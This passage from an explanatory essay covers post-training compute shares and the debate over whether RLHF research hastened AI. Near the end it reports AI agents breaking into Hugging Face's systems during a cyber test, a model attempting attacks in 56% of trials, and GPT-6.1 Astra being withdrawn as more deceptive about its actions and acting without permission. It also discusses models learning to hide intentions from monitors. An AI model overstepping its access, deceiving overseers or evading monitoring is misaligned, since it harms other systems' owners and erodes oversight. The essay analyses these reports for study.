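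Even the higher figures are small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though that includes the cost of running its models for customers.

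### Post-training's share of compute

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI made much of its progress by increasing pretraining about a millionfold, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. At the beginning of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending on reinforcement learning was still "small for all players", in a passage quoted by the newsletter Signal to Noise. This changed quickly at some companies, according to developers' own figures.

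| Model | Date | Post-training compute compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | Just under 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | About 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 5%, added to V3's pretraining |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About equal, if xAI's chart is to scale |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | More than 10% |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | More than 100% |

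DeepSeek's figures are the most useful because they come from one company and show a roughly thirtyfold rise. Its technical report for V3 gives about 2.7 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training. The later *Nature* paper on R1 gives 147,000 GPU-hours for turning V3's base model into a reasoning model. These figures leave out failed runs and experiments.

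The figure for Grok 4 is much less well supported. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* cites this as further evidence of the industry's move towards post-training. A chart at the launch seemed to show that xAI had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but its vertical axis had no labels, as Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, pointed out. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million in total, but that estimate can't confirm the chart because it rests partly on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up its training.

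Composer is a coding model from Cursor, which makes software for programmers. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says the company increased reinforcement learning 20-fold over the previous version and used more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. That share is not in the table because the additional training probably includes more pretraining on code.

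These percentages describe only the runs that produced the finished models. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research. A company could therefore use little post-training compute in its final run and still use a lot to work out how to do that run.

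Developers could afford to spend much more on reinforcement learning because they had started from a low level. If pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 200, so the developer gets a hundred times as much reinforcement learning as at the start for about twice the money. A third raises it to 1,100, five and a half times the previous total.

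The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that such increases will soon become impractical. He estimates from OpenAI's published results that a developer needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same improvement as letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. In a reply, Epoch AI accepts part of his argument but points out that the data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since OpenAI trained those models. If Ord is broadly right, post-training's share was able to grow rapidly because developers had spent so little on it before, and that growth won't be repeated.

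### Whether post-training is still cheap

The cost of post-training depends on what a developer wants from it. Turning a base model into a polite assistant that follows instructions is still cheap relative to pretraining. A few thousand good examples make a large difference, and other models can now provide much of the feedback. OpenAI did something close to this in 2022, and it hasn't become more expensive since.

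Training a model to compete on difficult reasoning or long pieces of work now takes a substantial amount of compute relative to pretraining. At Cursor, it took more compute than pretraining, and at DeepSeek more than a tenth as much. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published comparable shares for their latest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether their post-training now uses more compute than pretraining. Post-training has certainly become a large expense in absolute terms, since even a tenth of a frontier model's pretraining budget is a lot of money, and labs also pay for experts and training environments.

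Cursor's high share also depends on another company having paid for pretraining. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had pretrained and released openly, so it could spend its own money on post-training. It has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI, using ten times as much compute in total. Despite its success with post-training, Cursor has evidently decided that it needs better pretraining too.

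## Whether alignment research deserves credit or blame for ChatGPT

RLHF came largely from researchers who were trying to make AI safe. Their field, alignment research, aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, and many of its researchers worry that future systems could escape human control. After ChatGPT's launch, alignment researchers disagreed about whether their work had reduced that danger or brought it closer.

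### From simulated robots to customers' requests

Paul Christiano did much of the early work on RLHF. He ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and had left for the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him. Eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) why he had worked on the method and why he still thought that work was worthwhile.

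He believed the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they judged highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because people can't always foresee consequences and a system might behave well until it was in a position to do harm. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, but these also required a system to learn from expensive human judgements. RLHF was meant to show that this could be done, which most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 had thought impractical.

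In the first experiments, published in 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, so nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip, for example. Christiano had considered starting with computer-generated judgements, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that feedback from people would be more compelling.

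An early attempt to apply RLHF to language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to use RLHF as a step towards debate, started a larger team in 2018. Christiano took it over when Irving left for DeepMind. After the team's work on summaries, some of its members began applying RLHF to OpenAI's products, and that effort became InstructGPT.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls the project a joint effort of OpenAI's alignment team. It describes GPT-3 as misaligned because OpenAI had trained it to predict web pages, while users wanted it to follow their instructions helpfully and safely. Customers' complaints that the product ignored their requests were therefore complaints about misalignment, and the same training addressed the commercial problem and the alignment problem. The researchers claimed only to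 have aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, not with human values in general.

### Alignment that customers will pay for

On the hopeful view of this history, training a model to do what people want also makes it more useful, so developers will pay for it voluntarily. InstructGPT was encouraging because its training was cheap, raters strongly preferred its outputs, and it lost fairly little performance on most standard tests. Companies have little reason to avoid a technique with such a low alignment tax.

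Researchers at Anthropic found signs that the tax might even disappear as models grew. In 2021, Askell and colleagues proposed building a helpful, honest and harmless general-purpose assistant as a testbed for alignment research. They found that simple measures, like a prompt describing such an assistant, helped larger models more and did not reduce their performance. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF made Anthropic's small models worse at standard language tests but made its large ones better when the prompt contained no worked examples.

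Size alone evidently doesn't stop a model from losing ability when it is aligned, so the most capable models won't necessarily lose the least. The largest InstructGPT model was bigger than any of Anthropic's and still got worse at translation and at arithmetic with facts from a passage.

The hopeful argument also covers only the kinds of alignment that customers notice. Customers can tell at once when a model ignores an instruction, and will pay for a model that follows instructions. They can't easily tell whether a model would behave differently if nobody were watching, and they may not pay much to prevent harm to someone else.

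### The charge that RLHF sped up a race

Critics argue that if alignment research such as RLHF makes models easier to sell, the revenue pays for more powerful models, and safety researchers have less time to prepare for them. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more commercially later, but thought companies would have adopted it for their own reasons by then.

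Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the essay appeared, found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's success. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with at least half of this effect because he thought it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He was wrong about that, because ChatGPT also had a newer base model, and Christiano pointed out that capability had increased significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

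Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. The invention of the transformer, the release of GPT-3 and Google's decisions had all affected investment too, and if each received credit on that scale, he argued, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later noticed a flaw in this argument. When many independent factors affect a total, their variances add up, not their typical sizes:

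$$
\sigma^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2
$$

Here σ is the typical variation in the total, and σ₁ to σₙ are the typical effects of the separate factors. If 100 factors each move investment up or down by about $10 billion, the variance is 100 × 10² = 10,000, and the typical variation in the total is its square root, $100 billion. So a hundred different events could each have had a $10 billion effect.

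Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka had meant $10 billion out of a 2023 total that he guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion, or 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result.

| Who made the estimate | Cause | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
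| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | 8 to 16 weeks |

Neither man could check these guesses. Habryka's was higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards general-purpose AI than most investment does. Both also suspected that the number of new companies and people entering the field might matter more than the date.

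Christiano also thought that holding RLHF back would have had downsides. People would have underestimated language models for longer and then adjusted more abruptly when they found out. Spending on training would have started from a lower level, leaving more room for a sudden increase later. One commenter answered that it would be better still if everyone decided not to rush. Whether slowing down would have helped depends on what researchers could have done with the extra time. Christiano expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones. If he was right, a delay in 2022 would have gained them little.

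### Approval and safety

A different criticism is that RLHF trains a model to earn people's approval, which does not necessarily make it safe. Some of this problem comes from careless rating, which a developer can reduce by paying raters more and giving them more time. But even a careful rater may be unable to find a subtle flaw in a long program. Raters also can't know how a piece of advice will turn out, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed. Different raters want different things, but the reward model gives each response a single score. And if a model behaved well only while people were judging it, good ratings would not reveal that.

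Christiano accepted that RLHF would not solve such problems by itself, but he disagreed with critics who said it hides problems and so stops anyone from fixing them properly. He argued that without RLHF, developers would use other quick fixes. He also argued that researchers could still study models trained without it, and that RLHF would give them more realistic examples of the failures that worried him, in which a model misleads its overseers.

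Some critics thought it safer to leave a model as a text predictor and direct it with careful prompts. Its responses would then stay close to what people actually write, whereas reinforcement learning can push a model towards anything that scores well. One commenter illustrated the worry with two imaginary models. The developer trains the first with rewards from a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether it is telling the truth. The second learns only to copy what the first writes. Their text is identical, but the probe would probably rate the first as more truthful, because that model was trained to get high ratings. Using the probe in training would therefore make it less useful for checking whether the model was telling the truth.

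Christiano replied that almost all the differences his critics described come from supervised fine-tuning, so avoiding reinforcement learning would not remove them. He guessed that equally useful models differed little in safety and that researchers would have to measure the difference. The probe example shows how optimising a measure can make it unreliable, but it was a thought experiment, and neither side offered measurements of the difference in risk.

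### Whether a similar product would have come anyway

If supervised fine-tuning alone would soon have produced something like ChatGPT, RLHF research deserves less credit and less blame. It might have, since Google's FLAN team had developed instruction tuning as ordinary research on language, and Christiano thought ChatGPT's effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it only on good example conversations.

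He based this partly on the real but modest differences he had seen between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned by supervised methods, and text-davinci-003, which added reinforcement learning. However, this comparison is an imperfect guide to what would have happened without RLHF research, because text-davinci-002 may itself have learned from answers written by models trained with RLHF.

LIMA is clearer evidence because it was competitive with text-davinci-003 using only supervised fine-tuning. But it had a different base model and was less robust than commercial products. It also appeared six months after ChatGPT, when people already knew what a good chatbot looked like.

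Habryka thought supervised training would fail on robustness. In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that became known as Sydney and was soon notorious for hostile replies. Relying on the writer Gwern's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, Habryka called the result "economically unviable". Another commenter replied that Microsoft might simply have trained Sydney badly, since text-davinci-002 and an early LaMDA also lacked RLHF but didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did. Habryka's argument is inconclusive because it rests on a guess about Sydney's training.

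The episode suggests why average ratings might understate the value of RLHF. One commenter guessed that RLHF made good responses only modestly better but prevented more of the bad ones. ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023, according to a UBS estimate. If one visitor in 1,000 had an alarming exchange, 13,000 people a day would have one. If training cut the rate to one in 10,000, the number would fall to 1,300. Contractors comparing a few hundred ordinary responses would hardly notice the difference, but it could determine whether a company was willing to keep the product online.

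It is also unclear who else would have developed RLHF. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic was the only other capabilities lab with its own RLHF system, and many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind had also trained its assistant Sparrow on human feedback, but Irving had moved there by then and worked on it. Christiano thought that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he credited with ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by concern about safety. All of these projects involved people who knew one another, so they can't show what the rest of the industry would have done.

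Without RLHF, supervised tuning would probably have produced a popular chatbot before long, though perhaps one that was harder to control. Companies already had strong base models, a working method and a commercial reason to improve it. RLHF research may have brought the product forward by months, but the evidence doesn't support a larger effect.

One commenter argued that this leaves Christiano with a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers' work on it made no difference, and if not, their work did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that the harm must be weighed against the benefits. So the value of the early start depends on what safety researchers did with it.

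Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up methods did not work well even with the full GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked with smaller models. He said he found this the most compelling argument against his work's impact.

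### Reinforcement learning as a hazard in 2026

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model could only write text for a reward model to score. By 2026, companies were training agents that run code and use other software, so a model could do damage before its training was finished. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that the company's existing tests had missed in a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model while it developed new tests and monitoring.

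The same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a reaction to that break-in specifically. It had also concluded that an unreleased model called Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

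A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called that an aspiration and acknowledged that AI companies would find it hard to match those industries' rigor.

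The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks and keep automated graders from seeing its step-by-step reasoning. If graders could see the reasoning, training might teach the model to hide its intentions from people who monitor it. This is the same concern as in the 2023 truth probe example, applied here to a company's own training.

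OpenAI still relies on post-training to make its models safer. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, it reported that Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of trials when run without its production safeguards. OpenAI partly credited the improvement to more careful grading during reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI designed the test itself, around a failure it already knew about.

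OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to act without permission than its predecessor, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The company hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, so it evidently thought different post-training could fix the problem. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that because alignment is less certain during training, the company relies more at that stage on monitoring models and isolating them from the internet.

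These incidents support the broader worry that a model trained to get a high score may learn to get it in ways nobody wanted. They don't directly vindicate the critics of RLHF, because agents now learn largely from rewards for completing tasks rather than from raters' approval, and companies had strong commercial reasons to develop that kind of training regardless of what Christiano's team did. The incidents also support Christiano's expectation that reinforcement learning would give researchers realistic failures to study, although in this case the failure was an attack on another company.

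The costs of OpenAI's later safety measures are a problem for the idea that developers will pay for alignment unprompted. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers, and that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. By December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were asking for common safety standards so that companies that took more precautions would not fall behind, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI said that its pauses had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It needed no such agreement to train InstructGPT, because the customers who benefited from the training were also paying for it.
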